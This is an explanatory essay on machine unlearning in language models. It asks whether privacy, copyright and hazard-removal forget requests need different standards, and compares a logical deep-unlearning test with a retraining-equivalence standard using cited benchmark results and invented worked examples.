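# Whether privacy, copyright and hazard removal need different consistency standards for forgetting in language models

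## What a forget request asks for, and how forgotten information can be inferred

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effects of chosen data from a trained machine learning model. Much recent work concerns large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Their predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to fit an enormous body of writing.

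A forget request is a demand that a model no longer hold or reveal some information, for the sake of a person, a rights holder or public safety. The idea began with privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand that an organisation erase their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) points out that this right suits services that keep data in an orderly form, such as Google, which could drop links from its index, and that it was not written with machine learning in mind. Developers now also face demands based on copyright and safety. A newspaper or a novelist may want a copyrighted text removed from a model, and a government may want a model that cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon.

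The scope of a forget request is unclear because a model can stop stating a fact and still infer it from other information it retains. Someone then has to decide how much of that information must also be removed.

### Removal and suppression

A hospital can delete a patient's record by removing a row from its database, but a language model has no equivalent row for a training document. Each document slightly changes a great many parameters that other documents also change, so nobody can cleanly isolate one document's effect afterwards, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024).

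Training data is a collection of files, so an engineer can delete a document and train a new model from scratch on the rest. The deleted document cannot have shaped the new model's parameters. In the strict sense, removal means eliminating the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Researchers commonly treat a model retrained this way as the gold standard of forgetting, but it requires a second training run. Liu describes a scheme that needs less computation, called SISA, which splits the training data into separate parts and trains a small model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only the model whose part held the data. The scheme is poorly suited to large language models because they gain so much from training on all the data together.

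Besides money, another obstacle is identifying what to remove. Liu's example is the statement that Biden is the US president, which appeared in news reports, books, text messages and Liu's own post. *PrivUn* (2026), a study of privacy unlearning, similarly describes private information as scattered through the training data and entangled with content that is not private.

Most methods for generative models therefore suppress certain outputs, whatever the parameters still hold. A developer may train the finished model a little further to make the unwanted answer improbable, or leave the model unchanged and put a filter between it and the user. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, as Bogen and colleagues observe, so the system as a whole still contains what the user no longer sees. Removing data does not ensure suppression either, because a retrained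 model can generalise its way back to something very like the deleted material. *Position* (2026), a paper on the term "machine unlearning", objects to using one word for both removal and suppression, because a method built to block disclosure can pass the usual tests while the influence of the data remains.

Those tests start from a forget set, the training data or facts that a request names for removal. Everything else is the retain set, which the model should handle as before. Where the forget set ends is a matter of judgement. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes a "real" forget set, the passages actually present in the training data, from an "ideal" one that adds every passage carrying the same information in other words. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, also expects forgetting to extend to paraphrases of the test questions. Overlap between sources, however,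 can be a reason to forget less. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on two newspaper articles, only one of them licensed. The model could be made to forget everything the unlicensed article reports, or only what it adds to the licensed one. The paper favours the narrower aim and argues that it would satisfy the law, though this is a claim by computer scientists rather than a court's finding.

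### Three requests and what survives them

Paraphrase is the easy case, because the same information is still there on the page. Inference is harder. Take three invented requests.

Ines Valk, a schoolteacher, asks a developer to make its model forget that she has multiple sclerosis, a diagnosis a local newspaper once printed. The developer removes every copy of the article from the training data. But another page in the data, about a charity run, mentions the drug she takes, which doctors prescribe for multiple sclerosis and little else. The model no longer contains a sentence stating her diagnosis, but anyone who asks it about the drug can infer the diagnosis in one step.

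A novelist asks the developer to make the model forget her detective story, and the developer removes the full text. The model can still infer from the remaining reviews and reading-group notes that the ferryman is the murderer. Copyright protects a work's original wording, images, characters or arrangement, not its ideas or facts. The murderer's identity looks more like a fact about the book than part of its wording.

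A public health agency asks the developer to make the model forget a published procedure for synthesising a nerve agent. The developer removes the paper but keeps general chemistry, because students and chemists need it. This may leave a derivable route, a chain of individually available facts and reasoning steps that leads to hazardous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues note that high-school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for some toxic molecules. They add that a formula is a long way from a finished substance, and that deleting all school chemistry to prevent the derivation would be excessive.

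Most people will not feel the same about all three leftovers. Valk seems to have gained nothing if a single question can still reveal her diagnosis, while the novelist has little obvious claim against a model that can discuss her plot. The agency cared about what someone could do with the paper's contents, not about the paper itself. Liu makes a related distinction between access revocation, where people take back private or copyrighted data that was in some sense theirs, and model correction, where a developer repairs a model that contains something undesirable. The reactions to the three cases are only intuitions so far, and a single rule for all of them would have to override some of those intuitions.

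### Where the inference comes from

The charity-run page is a supporting fact, meaning a retained fact that, combined with others, implies the forgotten one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a similar case with fictitious people. The target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model forgets this but still knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, the target follows by the family rules in their dataset. They call such forgetting superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning means forgetting the target and enough of its supporting facts that nobody can deduce it. Forgetting one supporting fact is sometimes enough. In this case, if the model also forgets who Wyatt's father is, nobody can deduce the target from the marriage alone.

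Most inferences outside family trees are less certain. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) consider a model that has forgotten who runs a company but retains the facts that a certain person oversees its operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. No single fact proves that this person is the chief executive, but together they leave little doubt. Valk's drug is also evidence but not proof.

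Even if the developer also deletes the charity page and every other sentence about Valk, an inference can still come from statistical patterns the model learned from similar people or similar works. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a developer has removed all of a person's data, and a user then types in her address and demographic details. The model produces a statement about her health based on what it learned about people like her. They hold that this statement could violate her privacy even if it is false. Deleting more records about her would not prevent the inference, because it doesn't rely on any.

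A similar problem arises with creative works. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted image of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own holiday photographs from places like Disney World. When prompted for Mickey Mouse, the model produces pictures that Bogen and colleagues think a court could judge substantially similar to the character.

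A model can also piece together a missing fact during training. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a language model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then identify the city. The paper calls this ability unreliable in the models of 2024, particularly in smaller models with complex structures to learn. Censoring explicit statements of hazardous knowledge from training data therefore leaves behind hints from which a model could infer it.

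The user can also supply part of the forgotten information. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who makes a model forget tigers entirely. The model keeps "cat", "big" and "striped" because it needs them for other purposes, so a user can write that a tiger is a big striped cat and then ask about tigers. With the right prompt, the unlearned model answers much as the original did. Even perfect removal would not prevent this, because a model that never trained on tigers can still combine the pieces. The paper argues this through illustrations and does not measure it. How well the method works for a long laboratory procedure depends on how much the user must already understand to write the prompt. The paper also limits its argument to content that developers want to forbid, and explicitly excludes privacy requests. For someone like Valk, the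 relevant example is Bogen and colleagues' case of the typed-in address.

Forgotten information can also come back through search and other tools, since many language models now run as agents that can query the web or a database before they answer. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects forgetting, using the RWKU benchmark, which tests facts about real public figures, and the books part of the MUSE benchmark, which tests knowledge of copyrighted books. The unlearning method trained the model to make the target answers less likely. Higher scores mean that more of the forgotten material comes back.

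| Benchmark | Before unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| MUSE (books) | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |

On RWKU, the unlearned model with tools did better than the original model without them. Some of the recovered information had evidently never been available from the parameters, so the score is poor evidence that unlearning failed inside the model. It does strongly suggest that unlearning alone will not make a fact unobtainable. Chen and colleagues then trained the model not to seek out the target, penalising both suspicious searches and leaked answers. The RWKU score with tools fell to 47.5, but the score for neighbouring facts, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. This is called utility loss, the loss of harmless knowledge or skill when a developer makes a model forget.

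Tools do not always restore what unlearning removed. When Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two unlearned models a simulated web search in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, average scores fell from 29.7 to 12.9 on the forgotten questions and from 34.9 to 17.3 on the retained ones. Since the models got worse on both, they were using the search badly, and the result doesn't count against Chen and colleagues' finding.

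### What a consistency standard must specify

A consistency standard defines which ways of inferring the forgotten information a developer must also block. It has to specify which of the four sources of inference it covers: retained facts, statistical patterns, the prompt, or search and other tools.

Lin and colleagues build this into their definition. They first declare an information-access boundary, which specifies the parameters, stored memory and tools that count. Within it, they take the highest expected recovery of the forgotten material across all permitted ways of questioning. An agent has unlearned if that figure is at or below a threshold, ε_f, and its performance on everything else drops by no more than a second threshold, ε_r. Moving the boundary can reverse the verdict with no change to the model. For example, with ε_f set arbitrarily at 50, the unlearned model in the first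 row of the table above passes if the boundary includes only its parameters (44.6) and fails if it includes search (68.6).

The boundary also determines what the developer has to do. Removal acts on training data, so it can address retained facts and, if enough data is removed, some patterns. It can't affect what a user types or a search engine returns. A standard that covers those sources therefore requires suppression, and Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to keep forbidden content out will need filters however well they unlearn.

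Naming the sources does not settle how much to delete from each. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) lists underspecified scope among the field's main difficulties, because deciding which questions a request covers requires determining when facts logically imply one another. Any supporting fact the developer deletes may also be one that somebody else needs. For example, the charity page that names Valk's drug also gives the date of next year's run.

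There are three possible answers to whether the same rule about surviving inferences suits Valk, the novelist and the public health agency. The first applies a single logical test to all requests. The forgotten information must not follow from what the model retains, so it must lie outside the deductive closure of the retained facts (those facts plus everything that follows from them under given rules). The second uses the retrained model as the standard for all requests, so a model has forgotten enough when it behaves as if the forget set had never been in its training data, whatever it can still infer. The third sets the standard by the purpose of the request, so a novelist may have no right to object to an inference that a developer must block for a patient.

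## The case for one logical test for every request

Someone who asks a developer to make a model forget a fact wants the fact gone, not just the sentence that states it. If the model keeps other facts that imply it, anyone can still work it out in a step or two. Whether one fact follows from others depends only on the facts and the rules of inference, not on who sent the request or why. So a model has not forgotten Ines Valk's diagnosis, the ferryman's guilt in the murder, or a step in the nerve agent procedure if the facts it keeps still imply it.

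Researchers who use a test of this kind mostly assume that one test is enough. Wu and colleagues discuss the GDPR and copyright law, then define a single test. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) likewise mention copyrighted and private material together and treat them alike from then on. Neither paper explains why the test shouldn't vary with the request, but a defender could point out that an auditor can apply a purely logical test without knowing anyone's motives, and that a developer can't get an easier test by reclassifying an awkward request.

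The argument depends heavily on the premise that every forget request is about information. Valk's request clearly is, but the novelist's may not be, because copyright probably doesn't give her any control over facts about her characters. If the premise holds, though, the requester's identity seems irrelevant to whether the information is gone.

### Forgetting a fact in every form

A demanding test is appealing partly because models pass undemanding ones so easily. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested models on facts about 200 well-known people and varied only the format of the question. One method trained Llama3-8B to refuse direct questions about these people. The probability of a correct answer then fell by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions, and less than 6% on multiple choice. The model also became 48% less likely to answer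 direct questions it was still supposed to answer, so it had apparently learned to refuse questions without forgetting the people.

Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that a chosen text becomes less likely, cut the probability of a correct answer by 42% on direct questions but by only 15% when the model had to spell the answer out character by character. Few people would accept that a model has forgotten when Stephen King was born if it can still pick 1947 from a list. Ye and colleagues conclude that forgetting must hold whatever form the question takes. Their own method redirects the model's internal representation of one person to another, for example from Stephen King to Donald Trump. It did better than the other methods on Llama3-8B, but the fall on multiple-choice questions was only 24.5%, and the model now answers questions about King with facts about Trump.

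Questions that use the forgotten fact as a step towards another answer give similarly uneven results. If a model has forgotten that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, it shouldn't be able to name the continent on which he held citizenship. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions of this sort in six logical forms and tried six unlearning methods on three models. The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target, then subtracts the change from the original parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B it reduced accuracy by 63.5% on chained questions like the one about Louis Joseph, but by 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Another method, PALU, reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 80% on direct questions but slightly improved it on the backward ones, so an evaluator who tried only direct questions would have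 judged it a success.

Some of this unevenness originates in training, before any unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that models forget a fact more readily if they originally learned it from several paraphrases. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested unlearning on six models that differed in the order of their earlier training. Four lost only one phrasing of the unwanted answer, while two also lost its paraphrases. The paper calls the broader loss "deep forgetting". This is weaker than the deep unlearning that Wu and colleagues define, because it covers rewordings but not inferences.

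A developer who accepts that forgetting has to cover rewordings is close to accepting that it has to cover inferences too. Most readers would call "Camila's child is Wyatt" a paraphrase of "Wyatt's mother is Camila", but Wu and colleagues list the step between them among their inference rules. That step takes only an understanding of the words, whereas deducing who Camila's child is from who her husband is takes a second fact about the world. Someone could reasonably draw the line there, so a defender of the logical test can't simply argue that longer inferences differ only in length and that there is no good place to stop. *Breaking Chains* (2024), a study of unlearning facts that link together, concedes that people may disagree over how many steps to cover, or whether to cover some of them at all. But forgetting must cover some inferences, and anyone who wants to exclude the rest needs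 a reason.

### Deep unlearning defined

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple of two objects and a relation. (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) means that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model's knowledge base, K, is the set of triples it holds. A rule has the form B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ → A, which means that if K contains triples matching everything on the left, the triple on the right follows. The rule for the Flores family is:

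(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

Put Camila for X, Xavier for Z and Wyatt for Y, and the target comes out.

The deductive closure of a set of facts K under a set of rules R, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules add nothing new. A method that removes a set of facts U from the model to forget a target k has deeply unlearned k if k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R), meaning k is outside the closure of the remaining facts. Unlearning that removes k but fails this test is superficial. A deep unlearning set is minimal if removing only part of it would not deeply unlearn k.

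The Flores family is small enough to do by hand. Let the model hold four facts:

- T, the target: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- F: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- H: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- W: Xavier's wife is Camila.

Besides the rule above, assume the obvious one that turns W into H.

| Facts deleted | What follows from the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T | H and F give T | Superficial |
| T, H | W gives H, then H and F give T | Superficial |
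| T, F | Nothing that leads to T | Deep and minimal |
| T, H, W | Nothing that leads to T | Deep and minimal |
| T, F, H, W | Nothing at all | Deep but not minimal |

There are thus two minimal sets of facts to delete. Deleting one removes the model's knowledge of Wyatt's father, while deleting the other removes its knowledge of a marriage.

Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removes, using the minimal set with the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps. Suppose the model also stores the fact that Camila is a banker, and a method removes T, H and the fact about her job. It has removed one of the two facts in {T, F} and two of the three in {T, H, W}, so recall is 2/3. F and the fact about her job are outside {T, H, W}. The model kept only F, so accuracy is 1/2.

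At a recall of 2/3, the target can still be deduced, because W gives H, and H and F together give the target. The same is true at any true recall below 1, since a deletion that achieves deep unlearning must contain some minimal set and therefore has a recall of exactly 1. A high recall below 1 may mean that the developer is close to the goal, but that is not much use to somebody in Valk's position.

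### The measured cost of forgetting one fact

To measure recall, Wu and colleagues needed facts whose implications they knew in full. Real knowledge bases were too incomplete, and some listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. The researchers therefore invented a family network, EDU-RELAT, with 100 fictitious people across four generations, 400 family relationships, 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules. They trained four language models on it until the models had learned the facts. They then made each model forget a single family relationship, and repeated this for 55 relationships.

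The experiments tested four methods: gradient ascent, task vector, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and Who's Harry Potter. Like gradient ascent, NPO makes the target less likely, but it limits how far the model drifts from the original. Who's Harry Potter uses an overtrained copy of the model to lower the probability of certain words as the model generates text. The table gives each method's average accuracy when its recall was at least 0.8.

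| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, 0.77, the model loses almost a quarter of the other facts to forget one. Passing the logical test would probably mean losing more, because a recall of 0.8 usually leaves the target deducible. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so most of the loss comes from removing the supporting facts, which may number more than ten for a single target. The damage was also concentrated among facts closely related to the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

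Who's Harry Potter scored very low because its recall stopped rising early, however strongly the researchers applied it. All four models are small and old by now. The two larger ones did better with the other three methods, and Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts connect. If this is true, it is encouraging for the logical test, though four models are a small sample.

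### Choosing which other facts to delete

The logical test does not settle which minimal set to remove. For more than half of the facts in EDU-RELAT, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets, and their random search may have missed others. In the Flores case, the developer can delete Wyatt's parentage or Camila's marriage. Both facts are true and also concern Xavier, who hasn't asked for anything to be removed. In other cases the choice is between a particular fact and general knowledge. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model can infer that Mount Fuji is a volcano from the crater at its summit and the fact that volcanic activity forms craters. To block the inference, a developer must delete either something about Mount Fuji or some basic geology. A request to remove a dangerous procedure raises the same choice between particular facts and basic chemistry.

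A defender can reply that standards often leave the means open. A building code specifies how much weight a floor must bear and leaves the choice of beams to the builder. It's true that having several ways to pass a test does not make the test wrong. But the people in a knowledge base, unlike beams, have interests. Somebody has to decide whether Wyatt's father or Camila's marriage matters more, and logic can't settle that. A developer who applies the same logical test to every request will still need a second principle for choosing among the ways to pass it, and that principle might well depend on who is asking and who would lose out.

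The usual measures of damage also leave out this loss. Wu and colleagues calculate accuracy only over facts outside the chosen minimal set. If a method removes only {T, F}, recall and accuracy are both a perfect 1, even though the model has lost a true fact about Wyatt that nobody asked it to forget.

### Choosing the rules

Deep unlearning is defined relative to a set of rules, so errors in the rules make its results unreliable. The rule in the Flores example usually holds, but it fails for stepchildren, because Xavier may have had Wyatt before he met Camila. Wu and colleagues also print two rules that would turn a son-in-law or daughter-in-law into a child (if A's child is C, and B's wife is C, then A's child is B). These may be misprints. If they were in the set, some facts were wrongly counted as support for a target. A missing rule causes the opposite error, because the developer then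 passes a model from which people can still infer the target.

Wei and colleagues use a language model as judge instead of fixed rules. They use YAGO3-10, a large knowledge graph built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, to guide questions to the unlearned model about facts near the target, and keep the facts it affirms with enough confidence. The judge, o4-mini, then rates from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts support the target. The target counts as forgotten if the rating is no higher than a threshold, γ. This method suits uncertain inferences, like the one from Valk's drug to her diagnosis, better than strict deduction does.

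In tests on 200 targets for each of two models, unlearning usually looked at least 20% less effective when the judge considered supporting facts as well as the target. The drop exceeded 30% in more than half of the settings. One model had largely forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it retained the claims that the firm is known for a company called Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two claims.

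That guess is reasonable, but the judge had already seen the answer. Finding support for a claim one has read is easier than arriving at it from scratch, and someone with only those two facts might never think to ask who designed the building. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of PhD students on a sample of 50 targets, which suggests that it read the evidence well. But the students worked under the same instructions, so the comparison can't show whether a stranger would discover the fact unaided. For some requests, the main risk may be that someone confirms what they already suspect, as an employer might if they thought Valk was ill.

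The bigger difficulty for a uniform standard is that the verdict now depends on settings. When Wei and colleagues required more confidence before admitting a supporting fact, fewer facts reached the judge and unlearning looked more effective, although the model had not changed. Someone must choose that confidence level and γ, and a single test would apply the same values to requests from a patient, a novelist and a public health agency. The definition of deep unlearning gives no reason to expect that the same values would suit all three.

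### Whether a minimum cut limits the damage

The best reply to the worry about lost knowledge is that a developer only has to break one link in each chain of reasoning that leads to a target, not delete everything that supports it. Wang and colleagues built a method called DUMIC on this idea and tested it on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. Both are much larger than the models that Wu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues used, which had at most about 8 billion parameters.

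DUMIC starts from the subject of the target fact, prompts the model for related facts, and follows each one until it reaches the target's object. Since a model's answers omit some of the facts it stores, DUMIC also decodes names from the model's intermediate layers and checks whether they provide further links. A language model then removes paths whose facts don't jointly support the target, and DUMIC keeps only facts that the model under test stores.

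The last stage is the minimum cut. Each supporting fact gets a weight equal to the model's confidence in it, and the method picks the set of facts with the smallest total weight that breaks every path it found. If a model is 90% confident of Camila's marriage and 70% confident of Wyatt's parentage, and these two facts form the only path, the cut removes the parentage. The developer then applies an ordinary unlearning method to the target and the cut together. The method uses confidence to estimate how much is lost when a fact is removed because confidence is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how much the fact matters to Wyatt.

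For each model, Wang and colleagues targeted the 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels with the most supporting paths among those the model knew. Most involve relations between characters, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley being siblings, which a model can infer from their shared parents. The researchers compared deleting only the targets, deleting the targets and the minimum cut, and deleting the targets and every supporting fact the search had found.

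Effectiveness measures how much the model's confidence in the supporting paths has fallen, and a score of 1 means every path is broken. Local utility is the share of nearby facts on which the model gives the same answer as before. The table shows averages over the five unlearning methods in the study, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Facts deleted | Size of forget set | Effectiveness | Local utility |
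|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets only | 100 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

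Deleting all the supporting facts can ruin a model. Gradient ascent and NPO each reduced Gemma's local utility and its score on a reasoning test to zero. Both methods still got a perfect effectiveness score of 1.000, because the measure counts a path as broken whenever the model gets one of its facts wrong, and a ruined model gets them all wrong. An effectiveness score therefore means little without the utility score.

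The minimum cut avoids this collapse. On Gemma, it brought average local utility back to 0.90, almost the level for deleting the targets alone, but effectiveness reached only 0.63, so much of the supporting knowledge remained. On Qwen, it came close to the effectiveness of full deletion, but local utility fell from 0.89 to 0.79. These results support the reply's claim that the minimum cut reduces utility less than full deletion would, but it did not achieve thorough forgetting with a negligible loss of utility on either model.

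Some of the gain also comes from using a larger forget set. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set on Qwen to 236 examples, the same size as the set that includes supporting facts chosen by minimum cut, average effectiveness rose from 0.76 to 0.84. Choosing the supporting facts by minimum cut added about 0.07 more, roughly half the gain the main comparison suggests, but it lowered local utility with all five methods, from 0.87 to 0.79 on average.

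Deleting only the targets already scores 0.76 on Qwen, which is also odd because this setting is supposed to leave the supporting facts alone. The 100 targets may support one another, since they come from the same densely connected cast of characters, so deleting one could break paths to the rest. Alternatively, the deletion may have damaged neighbouring facts. Either way, superficial and deep unlearning differ less on this model than their definitions suggest.

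The local utility score also leaves out the supporting facts, just as accuracy does in EDU-RELAT. On Qwen the cut added 136 examples to the forget set, and losing the facts in them would not lower local utility. This hardly matters with wizards, but if the same method were run on real families, those facts would be true statements about other people.

Another way to limit the loss is to protect facts closely related to the target during unlearning. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to forget facts from Wikidata while keeping its answers on related ones. On a scale where 1 is complete forgetting, their method scored 1.000 on both direct questions and questions needing several steps, against 0.635 and 0.406 for NPO. Its score for retained facts was 0.698, slightly below the untouched model's 0.728. But NPO scored 0.938 on the same retained facts, well above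 the untouched model, and since a model shouldn't know more after unlearning than before, it's hard to say what the retention score measures. The test is also easier in one respect. In the paper's example, the model must forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, and the harder question asks which physicist who developed relativity won one. That question checks whether the model can still use the forgotten fact, not whether other facts imply it.

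A minimum cut can only break the paths that the search finds. DUMIC found at least one valid path for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma. But on Gemma it retained 1,376 paths, while a search of a reference graph built from the novels produced 2,794. Deep unlearning, as Wu and colleagues define it, fails if a single path survives. A developer who relies on the search can therefore show that the target has become harder to infer, but not that it can no longer be inferred.

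The results also get worse as the number of requests grows. On Qwen, average effectiveness with the minimum cut was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The effectiveness of SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, dropped from nearly 1 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suspect that the search covered the additional targets less well and left more of their paths intact. A better search would help if they are right, but it won't be enough if the deletions interfere with one another inside the model. In that case, a developer with thousands of forget requests would have trouble meeting the logical standard for most of them.

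## The case for retraining as the single standard

The logical test requires someone to list the rules of inference that count, and a developer must then choose whether to delete Wyatt's parentage or Camila's marriage. A retraining standard requires neither, because it lets the unlearned model draw any inference that a model trained without the forget set can draw. If the forget set holds only the statements that Wyatt is Camila's child, the retrained model can still infer this from the marriage and the parentage, so the unlearned model may do so too.

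### Exact and approximate unlearning

The retraining standard is older than large language models. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, called unlearning complete when the unlearned system gives the same prediction for every input as a system retrained without the deleted data. Nobody could then discover, by querying the system or even by inspecting it, that the data had ever been there. The predictions don't have to be correct. If both systems mistake a harmless program for malware, the unlearning is still complete.

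Some simple models learn by counting, so they can meet this condition exactly. Suppose a malware detector has seen 200 malicious scripts, 50 of which contain a certain command. It estimates the chance that a malicious script contains the command as 50/200, or 0.250. To forget one of those 50 scripts, the developer subtracts one from each count and gets 49/199, or about 0.246. Retraining without the script would produce the same counts. When Cao and Yang applied this method to a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector for malicious JavaScript, it took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

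A language model keeps no such counts. Its training also involves chance, since the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that two models trained on the same data can end up with different parameters, and that two models trained on different data can end up with the same ones. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model therefore proves little. Their definition compares all the models that each procedure could produce, with their probabilities. In the notation of *Position*, exact unlearning requires

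ℒ(Θ′) = ℒ(Θ_R)

where Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is a model trained on the retained data R, and ℒ is the probability distribution over the models that a procedure might produce. SISA meets this condition because it really does retrain the part of the model that held the deleted data. The price can be high. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Bourtoule and colleagues gained only a 1.36-fold speed-up over full retraining and lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy, though transfer learning, which starts from an already trained model, can recover much of the loss.

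Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close:

Dist(ℒ(Θ′), ℒ(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Dist can measure the difference between the parameters or between the answers to a set of prompts, and τ is the largest difference the developer will accept. A common version, which comes from work on differential privacy, uses two numbers, ε and δ. For every set of outcomes S, it requires

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

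and the same with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small exception.

### Why a low probability can pass and zero can fail

In an invented example, Ines Valk's forget set contains both the newspaper article and the charity page that names her drug. A user writes that Valk, a 38-year-old schoolteacher, has seen a neurologist about numbness in her hands, and asks whether she has multiple sclerosis. The original model gives a 0.90 probability of yes. The developer then trains five models without the forget set, each from a different random start, and they give probabilities of 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.15, an average of 0.12. None of the five was trained on anything about her diagnosis, so their answers come from base rates, meaning how often people of her age with her symptoms turn out to have the disease.

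The table applies the ε version of the definition to this one question, with δ set to 0.

| Chance that the model answers yes | Smallest ε at which it passes |
|---|---|
| 0.90 (before unlearning) | 2.17 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.00 | None |

If the developer sets ε at 0.2, a model that answers yes with probability 0.12 or 0.14 passes. Its answer is still a guess about Valk's health, but no better a guess than that of a model trained without the deleted pages. A model that answers yes with probability 0.40 fails. That figure is far above those of all five retrained models, so something from the article or the charity page is probably still raising it.

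A model at 0.00 fails for every ε unless δ is at least 0.12, because a model that never answers yes cannot match one that does so about one time in eight. The definition thus penalizes complete silence more than a partial leak, which is reasonable because silence can also reveal information. Suppose an employer asks the same question about ten other teachers with numb hands and gets a figure near 0.12 each time, but gets zero for Valk. The difference suggests that somebody deleted something about her, and that she probably had the diagnosis, since people rarely ask a developer to delete a diagnosis they never had. Cao and Yang's condition prevents this inference, because complete unlearning would make Valk's figure similar to those of the other ten teachers.

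The differences among the five retrained models also give the developer a natural scale for the tolerance, since it makes no sense to demand that an unlearned model be closer to the retrained models than they are to one another. The threshold γ in the logical test has no such scale. For longer answers, the retrained models may differ too much from one another to set a useful tolerance. Bogen and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data can produce significantly different outputs for the same prompt, and that it is hard to judge whether a difference matters.

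### The source of a surviving inference

The best argument for the retraining standard is that a surviving inference rests on data that nobody has objected to. The retrained models reach 0.12 from medical writing and facts about other patients, and Valk has no obvious claim over either. Bogen and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They say that if the complaint is that a company used someone's personal data without consent, further inferences about that person may be unobjectionable, as long as the company handled the training data and prompts behind them with proper consent.

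That proviso matters because people can fail to object without consenting. If Valk had named only the newspaper article, the charity page would have stayed in the training data, though she might have objected to it if she had known about it. So the argument is much stronger for a neurology textbook than for another page about her.

The standard also needs no list of logical rules. *Position* points out that anyone who defines forgetting through a knowledge graph has to decide how far a deletion should spread, which the training data does not determine. With a retrained model as the reference, the developer observes which inferences the model still makes, including uncertain ones that strict deduction would miss.

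Retraining is sometimes the stricter standard. *Position* describes a developer who, without permission, trains a model on worked mathematical solutions generated by another company's model. The model gets better at mathematics in general. Later the developer has to make the model unlearn the solutions, and teaches it to refuse the questions in that dataset. This is not enough under the retraining standard. If a model trained without the solutions would be worse at new problems, the unlearned model must become worse at them too. The logical test is of little use here, because a general skill is not a fact that follows from other facts.

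### Whether anyone can make the comparison

A developer who could afford to train the reference model would have little need for another unlearning method. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), even partial retraining is too expensive for models with billions of parameters.

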